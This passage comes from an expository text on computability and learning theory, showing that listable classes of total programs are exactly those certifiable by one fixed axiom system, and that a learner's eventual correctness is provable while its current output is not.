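Conversely, every listable class can be certified. Given a computable list of total programs for the class, we can extend a true axiom system with the statement that each program on the list is total. These new axioms are true, and they certify a program for every member of the class. A class is therefore listable exactly when some true axiom system of this kind can prove, for each member, that a specific program computing it is total. In this sense, the classes we can design for in advance are those whose members all have programs we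 can certify with one fixed set of axioms.

Stronger axioms can certify a program for any particular member of B, but no single axiom system can do so for all of them. We can prove that the learner eventually reaches a correct program for every member. This proof gives a developer a guarantee about the training method, but not about the program it has produced so far.
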